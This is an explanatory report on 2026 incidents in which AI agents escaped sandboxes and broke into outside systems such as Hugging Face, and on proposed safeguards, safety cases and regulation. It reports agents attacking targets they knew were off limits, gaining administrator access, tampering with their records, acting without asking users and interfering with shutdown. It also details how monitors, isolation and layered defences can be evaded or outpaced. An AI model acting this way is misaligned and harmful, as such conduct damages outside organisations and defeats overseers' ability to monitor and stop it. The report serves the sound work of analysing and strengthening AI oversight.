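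Misconfiguration explains Anthropic's incidents better than it explains OpenAI's. Claude had been given false information about its environment, whereas OpenAI's agents often attacked Hugging Face after identifying it as off limits. However, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 continued after identifying its target as real.

People only partly succeeded in noticing and stopping the agents. AISI did so after up to three days. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, but by then many had stopped for reasons nobody has fully explained. OpenAI had investigated related activity twice and resumed testing, and the first Anthropic incidents went undetected for about three months. The damage stayed small partly because the agents had limited goals. If they had been trying to stay hidden or do harm, the same delays could have led to far more damage.

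Pessimistic predictions about what superintelligence would do also go beyond the evidence. The agents were resourceful, but they misunderstood how OpenAI would score them and missed an easy way to succeed. More careful operators could have prevented much of what happened, for example by testing whether the network was closed or by stopping the experiment after the June alert. Agents that were not superintelligent and had no hostile aim defeated containment that experts believed was sound, but this does not establish that better containment would fail too.

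### Evidence that would separate the readings

The most useful experiment would give models of increasing capability the same mix of solvable and impossible tasks in an environment that really is closed, with clear instructions about which systems they may touch. If misconfiguration is the main cause of violations, they should almost disappear on the solvable tasks, however capable the model. If agents generally learn to treat limits as obstacles, violations should persist and increase with capability.

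The incidents so far do not show whether newer models are more likely to stay within their limits. Of the three Anthropic models involved, only the newest stopped on its own, which the company finds cautiously encouraging. But the three incidents involved different tasks, so they are not a controlled comparison, and the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face was not meaningfully older than its better-behaved rivals.

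Researchers would also have to find what caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. The agreement with OpenAI left all three questions out of the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI has since published its own findings on training, but a stronger test would be to correct the faulty rewards, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour returns.

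There may be little time for this work, because nearly everything investigators know about the agents' motives comes from reasoning the agents wrote in readable language. If later models are also harder to monitor, as GPT-6 Astra is, a similar breach could leave much less evidence of why it happened.

Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to publish. The security company Manifold has collected 59 public reports of agents taking harmful actions their operators did not intend, between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median delay before disclosure was 70 days and that fewer than a quarter of the reports fully explained the root cause.

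## The security mechanisms proposed and the evidence for each

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI rebuilt the systems it uses to train and test its models. Much of the public evidence about how security mechanisms perform against current AI comes from that work, so this evidence is mostly OpenAI's account of its own defences. The mechanisms matter well before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the level called Critical, even if nobody plans to release it.

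### Isolated computing environments

Isolation keeps an agent away from computers, people and other agents that its task does not involve. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three barriers around the company's most advanced training runs. Sandboxes restrict what the model's programs may do. Virtual machines, which imitate separate computers in software, separate those programs from the physical machine. A network boundary cuts the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without any live internet access.

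Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the older version of these barriers failed in July, and that a review of past activity has since led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. OpenAI tested the new version by having its strongest models attack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found new paths to the internet, ways to escape hardened virtual machines, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. METR and Redwood Research also found several new vulnerabilities, which they announced in late October, three weeks after training resumed.

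Finding flaws this way helps if the company repairs them, but it does not show how many are left. Two teams searching independently can make a rough estimate. Suppose one team finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about 40% of all flaws, which puts the total near 20. Together the teams have found 14, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws. A more capable attacker may find flaws that neither team could have recognised, which is the main reason to expect isolation to weaken as AI improves.

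Isolation also has a limit that better engineering can't remove, because a system is useful only if its output reaches people, and a very persuasive or deceptive system might achieve its goals through them. Selling a model as an assistant that browses the web and edits files removes most of the isolation. OpenAI therefore uses sandboxes mainly during research and relies more on alignment and other controls as a model gains access to the outside world.

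### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model where its developer can't monitor it or shut it down. This is true whether a spy stole the copy or the model sent it out itself.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a company's weights and defines five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the one before.

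| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A competent professional | Several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, years, $1 billion |

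Their advice included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and hardening every program that handles them. They thought protection against the strongest attackers would take years of further investment.

The levels rest on expert judgement about human attackers, and AI undermines them in two ways. It makes skilled labour cheap, so a small group with good agents might mount an attack that once took 100 experts. The attacker may also be the company's own model, which already runs on the company's computers during training. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems.

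A limit on how much data can leave the building should be harder to defeat. If a model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and its machines can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying the weights out would take 100 days, or 10 days if the thief could compress them tenfold, and the traffic might reveal the theft. Beyond a certain point, greater intelligence does little to shrink a file further, although it might help someone switch the limit off. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to restrict outgoing data in this way. None of this protects models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

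### Limited permissions

Computer scientists have recommended since at least the 1970s that every program have only the access it needs for its job. For example, an agent that sorts invoices can read the invoice folder but has no password for the payroll system. This limits the damage from a mistake, a theft or a harmful goal, without anyone having to predict which will occur.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company has cut back standing privileges, meaning access that stays open when nobody is using it, and has removed vulnerable services that many jobs shared. OpenAI paused 25% of its production engineering projects to do this work, according to Brockman in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

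A permission protects people only if something other than the agent enforces it. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it continued tasks without asking users and sometimes turned to outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these reasons in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from a Wall Street Journal interview with the company's head of safety systems. Withholding a password might have restrained that model, whereas an instruction to ask first would not have done so reliably.

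Even well-enforced permissions can allow a harmful combination of harmless steps. Suppose an assistant's job requires permission to read customer records and send email. Together, these permissions let it send the records to a stranger. The number of such combinations grows quickly with the number of tools, and a more capable agent will find more of them.

The larger threat to this mechanism is that people will give an agent more access to get more work from it. An agent that does a whole research project needs code, data, chips and the freedom to run experiments. Once its owner grants that access, the agent doesn't have to bypass any restrictions to get it.

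### Monitoring what agents do

Live monitoring is meant to catch an agent that has got past the other barriers or is misusing its legitimate access. A monitor can read the agent's written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable as evidence, and watch actions such as commands, file transfers and network connections.

OpenAI's system works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger models, which examine the actions and the available reasoning. Investigating agents can then read the full record and call in staff. Using several stages can reduce the number of false alarms that reach staff. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of them dangerous. A detector that catches all ten but also flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions will produce about 1,000 false alarms, far too many for staff to examine properly.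 If a second stage clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps all ten dangerous sessions, staff receive about 20 cases, half of them dangerous.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes two main pieces of evidence that the system works, both from OpenAI. First, the company replayed the July records with the new monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This result is encouraging but easy to overrate, because OpenAI built the monitors after studying that incident. The second piece of evidence comes from a live incident in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three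 minutes later.

Monitors also have to follow whole sequences of actions, since each step may look harmless on its own. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access and added a monitor that reads the full sequence and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them than before, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity.

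One weakness of OpenAI's alert system is its response time, which could be about an hour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and for the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to show that the alert is false before they are expected to pause the work. The agents at Hugging Face took just under 13 hours to spread through its servers. Agents ten times as fast would need about 78 minutes, and agents 20 times as fast would need about 39, finishing before staff were expected to pause the work.

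The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the AI activity it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing power the monitoring covers. A company under competitive pressure could save money by monitoring less. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want the first capability threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the model.

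### Emergency shutdown

An alarm is of little use if nobody can stop the system. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, which can cut off a research job's access to its AI models. ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job. The job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier linked to a safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough.
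2. Whenever the job wants output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses permission and the engine produces no more output.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds after the order, because engines briefly store recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI wants to reduce this delay to zero.

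Two features of the design should make it hard to evade. The check takes place in the inference engine, so it does not depend on the researcher's own code. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the system also fails closed. If Control Room breaks down, the engines refuse every request, so an attacker cannot keep a model running by disabling the switch. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on frontier models at launch and would soon cover the rest. OpenAI also searches continually for models running outside the system.

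This arrangement is more promising than the one in the shutdown experiments, where models could interfere with the off switch on the computer they were using. A model under Control Room cannot keep running by refusing a shutdown order, because it never receives one. But the researcher's program can continue after the model stops, and so may any other software the model has already started. The switch also cannot stop a copy of the weights running on someone else's chips, so it depends on the mechanisms that keep the model inside.

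CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* stresses that the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. It also notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of times it has used the switch, or a false alarm rate. The delay before the order may matter more than the mechanism, since in June OpenAI's staff had an alarm and the power to stop the test but decided to let it run.

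### Limits in chips and data centres

Software controls protect people only from systems that run where the controls are installed. Limits built into hardware could, in principle, also restrict systems run by a careless developer who refuses to install those controls, or an escaped model running on rented machines.

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed one version in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A secure part of each AI chip would hold a digital licence and check that it was valid. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until an authorised body issued another. With 30-day licences, a data centre that broke the rules could keep running for up to a month. One-hour licences would cut that to at most an hour, but if the licensing service failed, every hospital and business using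 the same type of chip would also see its chips stop or slow down within an hour.

The evidence for hardware controls on AI chips is indirect. Phones already use secure hardware to reject unauthorised software, which shows that the basic technique works. But people have broken such locks, and a government that owns thousands of chips could take many of them apart to look for a weakness. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in September 2025 that future AI infrastructure would need kill switches in the hardware. He was describing what he wants, and there is still little public evidence about how such a switch would perform in a working AI data centre.

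An AI system cannot rewire a chip over the internet, so hardware should be harder for it to defeat than ordinary software. It could still look for flaws in the code that runs on the chip, or attack the body that issues the licences. A limit on computation also becomes less restrictive as AI methods improve. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, developers can do 27 times as much with the same permitted computation after three years.

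### Systems without goals of their own

The mechanisms described so far all restrain a system that might have goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio would rather build a system that has no goals. He and colleagues proposed such a design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

Scientist AI has two parts. One produces theories to explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both express their uncertainty as probabilities. The system does not choose answers for their effect on the world, so it should have no reason to deceive anyone or avoid being switched off. If the design worked, the argument that a machine would resist shutdown in order to pursue its goal would not apply to it.

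But people want AI that acts, so Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guard for ordinary agents. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that each proposed action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The threshold has to be extremely low. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, would cause about four disasters a year. To limit disasters to one a century, the guard would have to block anything riskier than about one in 365 million, and nobody could check estimates that small against experience.

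Unlike most safeguards, this one is supposed to improve as the system becomes more capable, because a stronger system should form better theories and estimate probabilities more accurately. So far the support for this is mainly theoretical, and nobody has demonstrated the design at the scale of a leading model. A user could also undo the safeguard by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out the answer. Together, the user and the system would behave like an agent, even though the system itself had no aims. Developers who can make more money from agents may not want the safer design.

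### Systems with mathematical guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Bengio, proposes that an AI system be proven safe before it acts. The approach needs a mathematical model of the world the system will affect, an exact definition of what counts as safe, and a program that checks a proof that the system will meet that definition. People would have to trust the world model, the safety definition and the checker, but they would not have to understand how the AI reached its plan.

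There is evidence for this on a small scale. Besides the proof of the seL4 kernel, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that some neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions had particular safety properties. Those networks had 300 artificial neurons each, far fewer than a frontier model. The lack of an exact definition of harm also remains an obstacle.

A correct proof still holds when the system it covers becomes more intelligent, but only if its assumptions hold too. A superhuman system might be very good at finding ways to violate them. A proof about a program normally assumes, for instance, that memory keeps whatever the program stores there. In 2014, researchers showed that repeatedly reading some rows of memory could change the contents of neighbouring rows, so a program could violate this assumption without doing anything the proof forbade. Proofs look most useful for narrow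 tasks with a good mathematical model, such as controlling a power grid, or for showing that the software around an AI has no flaws of certain kinds.

### What several layers can do together

None of these mechanisms is reliable enough on its own, so developers combine them, but a shared weakness can remove most of the benefit of combining them.

Suppose agents attempt 30 forbidden actions a day, and each of three security layers would stop 90% of them on its own. If the layers fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through, or about 11 a year. If they always fail on the same attempts, three get through every day.

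Reality will usually lie between these cases. Say that 1% of attempts exploit a weakness common to all three layers, which otherwise work independently.

| How the layers fail | Attempts that get through in a year |
|---|---|
| Independently | about 11 |
| Independently, except for a shared weakness that 1% of attempts exploit | about 120 |
| Always together | about 1,095 |

A shared weakness that affects one attempt in a hundred makes the total 11 times as large. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the total only from 120 to about 111, while removing the weakness would reduce it to 11 without any new layer. A company with limited money should look for weaknesses its defences share before it buys another one.

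In July, one common factor was shared infrastructure, which let agents that were supposed to be isolated find one another and reach the internet. Another may be AI itself, since OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the agent, its monitor and the sandbox tester all come from the same model family, they may overlook the same things. Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI systems for oversight an unsolved problem. Using monitors from a different developer, or adding a simple data limit that involves no AI, would make the layers less alike.

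The example also assumes that the attempts are independent. Agents that can talk to one another learn from each other's failures, so a layer that stops 90% of first attempts may stop a much smaller share after a week.

### What a safety case is

Engineers in dangerous industries often have to write a safety case before a system can be used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases for decisions about development as well as release.

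A much shortened case for an invented training run might look like this:

**Claim: no agent in this run will seriously damage outside systems.**

1. Agents cannot reach the internet. *Evidence:* the company's best model spent two weeks trying and failed.
2. If an agent gets out anyway, the monitor will notice within 15 minutes. *Evidence:* it caught all 300 escapes that staff staged.
3. Staff can stop the run within an hour of an alarm. *Evidence:* they did so in every unannounced drill.
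4. An agent cannot do serious damage in that time. *Evidence:* earlier attacks took much longer.

Writing the argument out makes it easier to attack. The monitor caught all 300 staged escapes, but a monitor that misses one escape in 100 would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. The result also applies only to escapes like the staged ones. The first and fourth steps both assume that the model will not become much more capable than the models the evidence comes from, but the purpose of the training run is to make it more capable.

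### OpenAI's September proposal

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. It says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally good enough to count as safety cases, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover this kind of training but not the use of the finished model, inside or outside the company.

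Each case would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would look for faulty tasks that reward cheating. They would also track whether models recognise tests, and the run could not go ahead if this recognition exceeded a set limit. Records of agents' actions would be kept in storage that nobody can alter, which is a sensible response to the agents that tampered with their records in July.

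卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed report in the Chinese business press, describes how a second member of staff would write a dissent, looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk separately. The training team would have to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody responded to a priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. A newly discovered flaw that might invalidate the case would also trigger a plan to pause every run it affected.

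These rules address the tendency of people with a deadline to explain warnings away, which isolation and monitoring cannot fix. The pressure remains because everyone with a veto works for the company, although auditors would get enough access to check the case. By November, Control Room required an approved case for every research job that used agents, so the proposal had at least some practical effect. Mowshowitz thinks full implementation would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice but doesn't know whether it would be enough.

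### What a safety case cannot yet establish

OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. An aircraft engineer can test a part until it breaks and use the result to predict how similar parts will behave, but nobody can test a superhuman system before it exists, and the behaviour of weaker systems may not be a reliable guide to it.

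A safety case for a superhuman system could not easily show that the system's containment will hold, that good behaviour in tests reflects good aims, or that reviewers would notice a serious mistake in the evidence. It can still show more limited things, such as that a known flaw has been fixed or that staff can stop a job in 35 seconds.

Deciding what the case should be about may be a deeper difficulty. Conitzer describes a working group in October 2026 that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. One member withdrew at the start because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with suggestions ranging from fixing cybersecurity flaws to understanding alignment deeply to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

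Conitzer concluded that the participants had different futures in mind. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, confined mostly to computers. Others imagined systems that run factories and robots but still reason in ways people can follow, or systems whose concepts people could not grasp. A safety case showing that every known route out of a data centre is closed might be adequate for the first future, but for the last, the people writing it would not know which dangers to list.

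## Whether safety standards need to be mandatory

OpenAI wrote its own rules on safety cases and can relax them at any time. A mandatory standard is a safety requirement that the law sets or adopts, backed by penalties for developers who do not meet it or by the power to stop them. Whether AI needs such standards depends on how careful developers would be without them and whether governments would do any better.

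### Why a developer may take too little care

A company deciding how much to spend on safety mainly considers its own losses. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of damage. It prevents an expected loss of $500 million, so it is well worth buying. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, the safeguard saves it just $50 million, and a company that considers only its own losses won't buy it. In 2026, much of the harm from AI agents fell on outsiders, such as Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into.

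Courts could correct this by making the company pay afterwards for all the damage. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better than regulation when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, and that it is cheap to run because courts act only after an accident. Liability works badly when a company can't pay for the harm it does or is unlikely to be sued.

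Frontier AI fits both descriptions. Developers know far more about their models than officials do. But Amodei fears attacks that would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's stock market listing in November, the largest ever, raised $81 billion. Even that would not cover such a loss. Victims may not sue if they never discover the break-in, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no court to sue in. The liability that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend therefore suits ordinary accidents better than catastrophes.

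Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate on 16 September 2026, calling for the government, not the companies, to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also calls for compulsory independent audits and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. Its main argument is that voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Reports of agent incidents have been slow and incomplete, which supports this argument. The letter does not specify what the standards would contain, which may be why the head of MIRI could sign it alongside Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies.

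### A race between two companies

Competition gives developers another reason to take too little care, which is why OpenAI wants shared standards. In a simple example, companies A and B each decide whether to hold back for safety or to race, and the numbers show how well each does.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

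If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A company always gains exactly 1 by racing, so any penalty above 1 makes holding back the better choice. With a penalty of 1.5, a company that races alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, and one that races against a racing rival gets 0.5 instead of 2. Both companies now hold back, each gets 3, and neither incurs the penalty. Shared standards without a penalty would not change the original payoffs. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes that Altman and Brockman's essay does not mention laws or government action, while Amodei asks for both.

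The penalty also has to account for violations that nobody catches. If inspectors catch half of them, the penalty must be more than twice what a company gains from a violation, and if they catch one in ten, it must be more than ten times the gain. If inspection is weak, the fine needed might be larger than a company could pay, and then only a power to stop the work would deter the company.

The best theoretical argument for voluntary restraint is that companies make this choice many times. Suppose two companies face it with every new model, and each holds back until the other races, after which both always race. The company that races first gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, when it gets 2 instead of 3. If each round matters half as much to it as the one before, the later losses add up to ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, or 1, which cancels the gain. If the companies care more about the future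 than that, restraint can last without a law, provided that each can see what the other is doing, which embedded evaluators could help with.

But a company that expects the next model to decide the race has no later rounds of competition to worry about. Its leaders might expect this during an intelligence explosion, so voluntary restraint is likely to be weakest at the most dangerous time.

The example also leaves out the public. If each company got 3 when both raced, neither would have any reason to want an agreement. There would still be a case for a law, because everyone else would still bear the risk.

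### A rival outside the law

Now suppose that B is a foreign company that the law does not reach. Only A faces the penalty of 1.5.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 2.5, B gets 1 | A gets 0.5, B gets 2 |

B still gains by racing, so it races. A then holds back, because it gets 1 by holding back and 0.5 by racing. Without the law, both would have raced and got 2 each. The law has halved A's result and doubled B's, and B is still racing. Many American opponents of mandatory standards have something like this in mind when they talk about China.

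A treaty that imposed the same penalty on B would bring both companies back to 3. Export controls might also work. B could get 4 by racing alone, but if a chip shortage cut that to less than 3, B would do better to hold back as well.

A lead gives a country some room to be careful on its own. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay uses up 12% to 23% of the lead. He also wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to build its successor. Two 90-day waits would delay developers by up to six months, although they could do other useful work in the meantime.

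The numbers so far are based on the assumption that the winner keeps control of what it builds. Suppose there is no penalty, but if either company races, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing alone is now worth 2.8, less than the 3 that each gets if both hold back. If the other company races, racing is worth 1.4 and holding back 0.7. Each company now wants to do whatever the other does, so they need a reliable way to check on each other more than they need a penalty. Governments that shared this view of the danger would find an agreement much easier to keep than governments that thought the winner would be safe.

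### The case against compulsion

The Trump administration prefers to leave safety to the companies. After meeting their executives in September, Trump said, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" (ABP Live, *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*). He had earlier said that the dangers Amodei described "won't happen", according to the Indian Express editorial *Let AI safety catch up*. In October the Department of Justice set up a task force on AI, or "super intelligence" as the administration now calls it. The task force is to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the memorandum quoted in The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Republicans in Congress have mostly followed the president (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

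The best arguments against mandatory standards apply even if the danger is real. One is that lawmakers would lock in the rules too early. In 2025 a legislature might sensibly have required developers to monitor their models' written reasoning. A year later GPT-6 Astra was much harder to monitor in this way, and companies might have been spending money to comply with a rule that required a failing method. The usual reply is that a law can set the goal and let an agency update the methods. That works only if the agency has competent staff, and it gives officials more discretion.

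Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries about how much discretion officials would have. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. A government could use such a power to favour its friends or punish a company for its politics. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) reports that Trump posted in October that the White House regards anyone who says "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". He named no penalty, but if AI companies needed a licence, a president who thinks this way could withhold it.

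Courts can review an agency's decisions, and a law can require the agency to publish its reasons and can limit what it may consider. These protections reduce the danger of concentrating power in a regulator but don't remove it. Power is also concentrated without a regulator, since a few executives then decide how much risk everyone else takes.

Compliance costs burden small companies most. A $10 million audit takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. A legislature can exempt small developers, and Amodei's proposals concern the frontier. Le Pogam also objects to rules that exempt small developers, arguing that they allow companies with many lawyers to write the rules and "close the club behind them". The signatories of the Senate letter would answer that this is why the government should set the standards. But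 the companies have much of the expertise, so officials would still depend on them for advice.

Open models raise a harder problem, because their developers cannot monitor or switch off other people's copies. A standard that required either would in effect forbid anyone to publish the most capable models. Supporters value open models because outsiders can study them and because they stop a few companies from controlling the technology. But if a model could do serious damage, regulators would worry that nobody could recall it. A law could exempt weaker open models, but above some level of capability lawmakers would have to choose between allowing open release and requiring developers to keep control of their models.

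The objection about China is correct if a rule restrains only one side and the winner can keep control of its AI. It is weaker against rules that protect a lead. A developer that fails to secure its weights can lose its whole advantage in a single theft, so a security standard might slow development somewhat and still help the country that imposes it. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten export controls on chips and related technology. Lawmakers were trying to add them to a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

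According to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside his company. Some critics want more to be mandatory than he does. Greg Casar, who introduced the House bill to ban superintelligence, responded to Amodei's second essay by saying, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

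### How voluntary promises have held up

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the race example, since a developer has the most to lose by holding back when a rival is close behind. In Anthropic's defence, stating honestly what it will do is better than making a promise it would break, and a pause by one company might only give the lead to a less careful one. Both points support a rule that binds every developer.

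OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI denies this and says that its research leaders in each area all report to its head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for biological and cyber risks, but it is unclear whether anyone below the head of safety still looks at the risks together.

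In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had helped investigate the breach. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but that he believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. OpenAI cites a "significant breach of trust" and denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even a justified dismissal may make other employees more cautious about speaking to evaluators, who depend on them for information.

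Companies have also given up time and revenue without any law forcing them to.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in summer 2026 | The Hugging Face breach and signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days in September | A research model reached the internet |
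| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Among other reasons, the model continued tasks without asking users |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve security and alignment; no incident |

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic's delay is the most encouraging case because no accident prompted it. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but they had fallen the week before, and one day's trading is only weak evidence that investors did not punish the company.

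OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to end the pause it began in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. OpenAI said that tests of its new barriers had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. But one of the flaws that METR and Redwood Research announced later that month could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, though they had not verified this (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

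Rivals do not have to stop when one company does. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's delay is also small compared with its progress. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if it stopped completely for six weeks, it would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92, or about 77% more than in a full year at the old pace.

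Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act. The other pauses fit that description too. Companies will accept delays of a few weeks, especially after an embarrassing incident, but none of these delays was long enough to test whether a company would give up its place among the leaders. Amodei himself says only a law can secure widespread compliance.

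### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in detail:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
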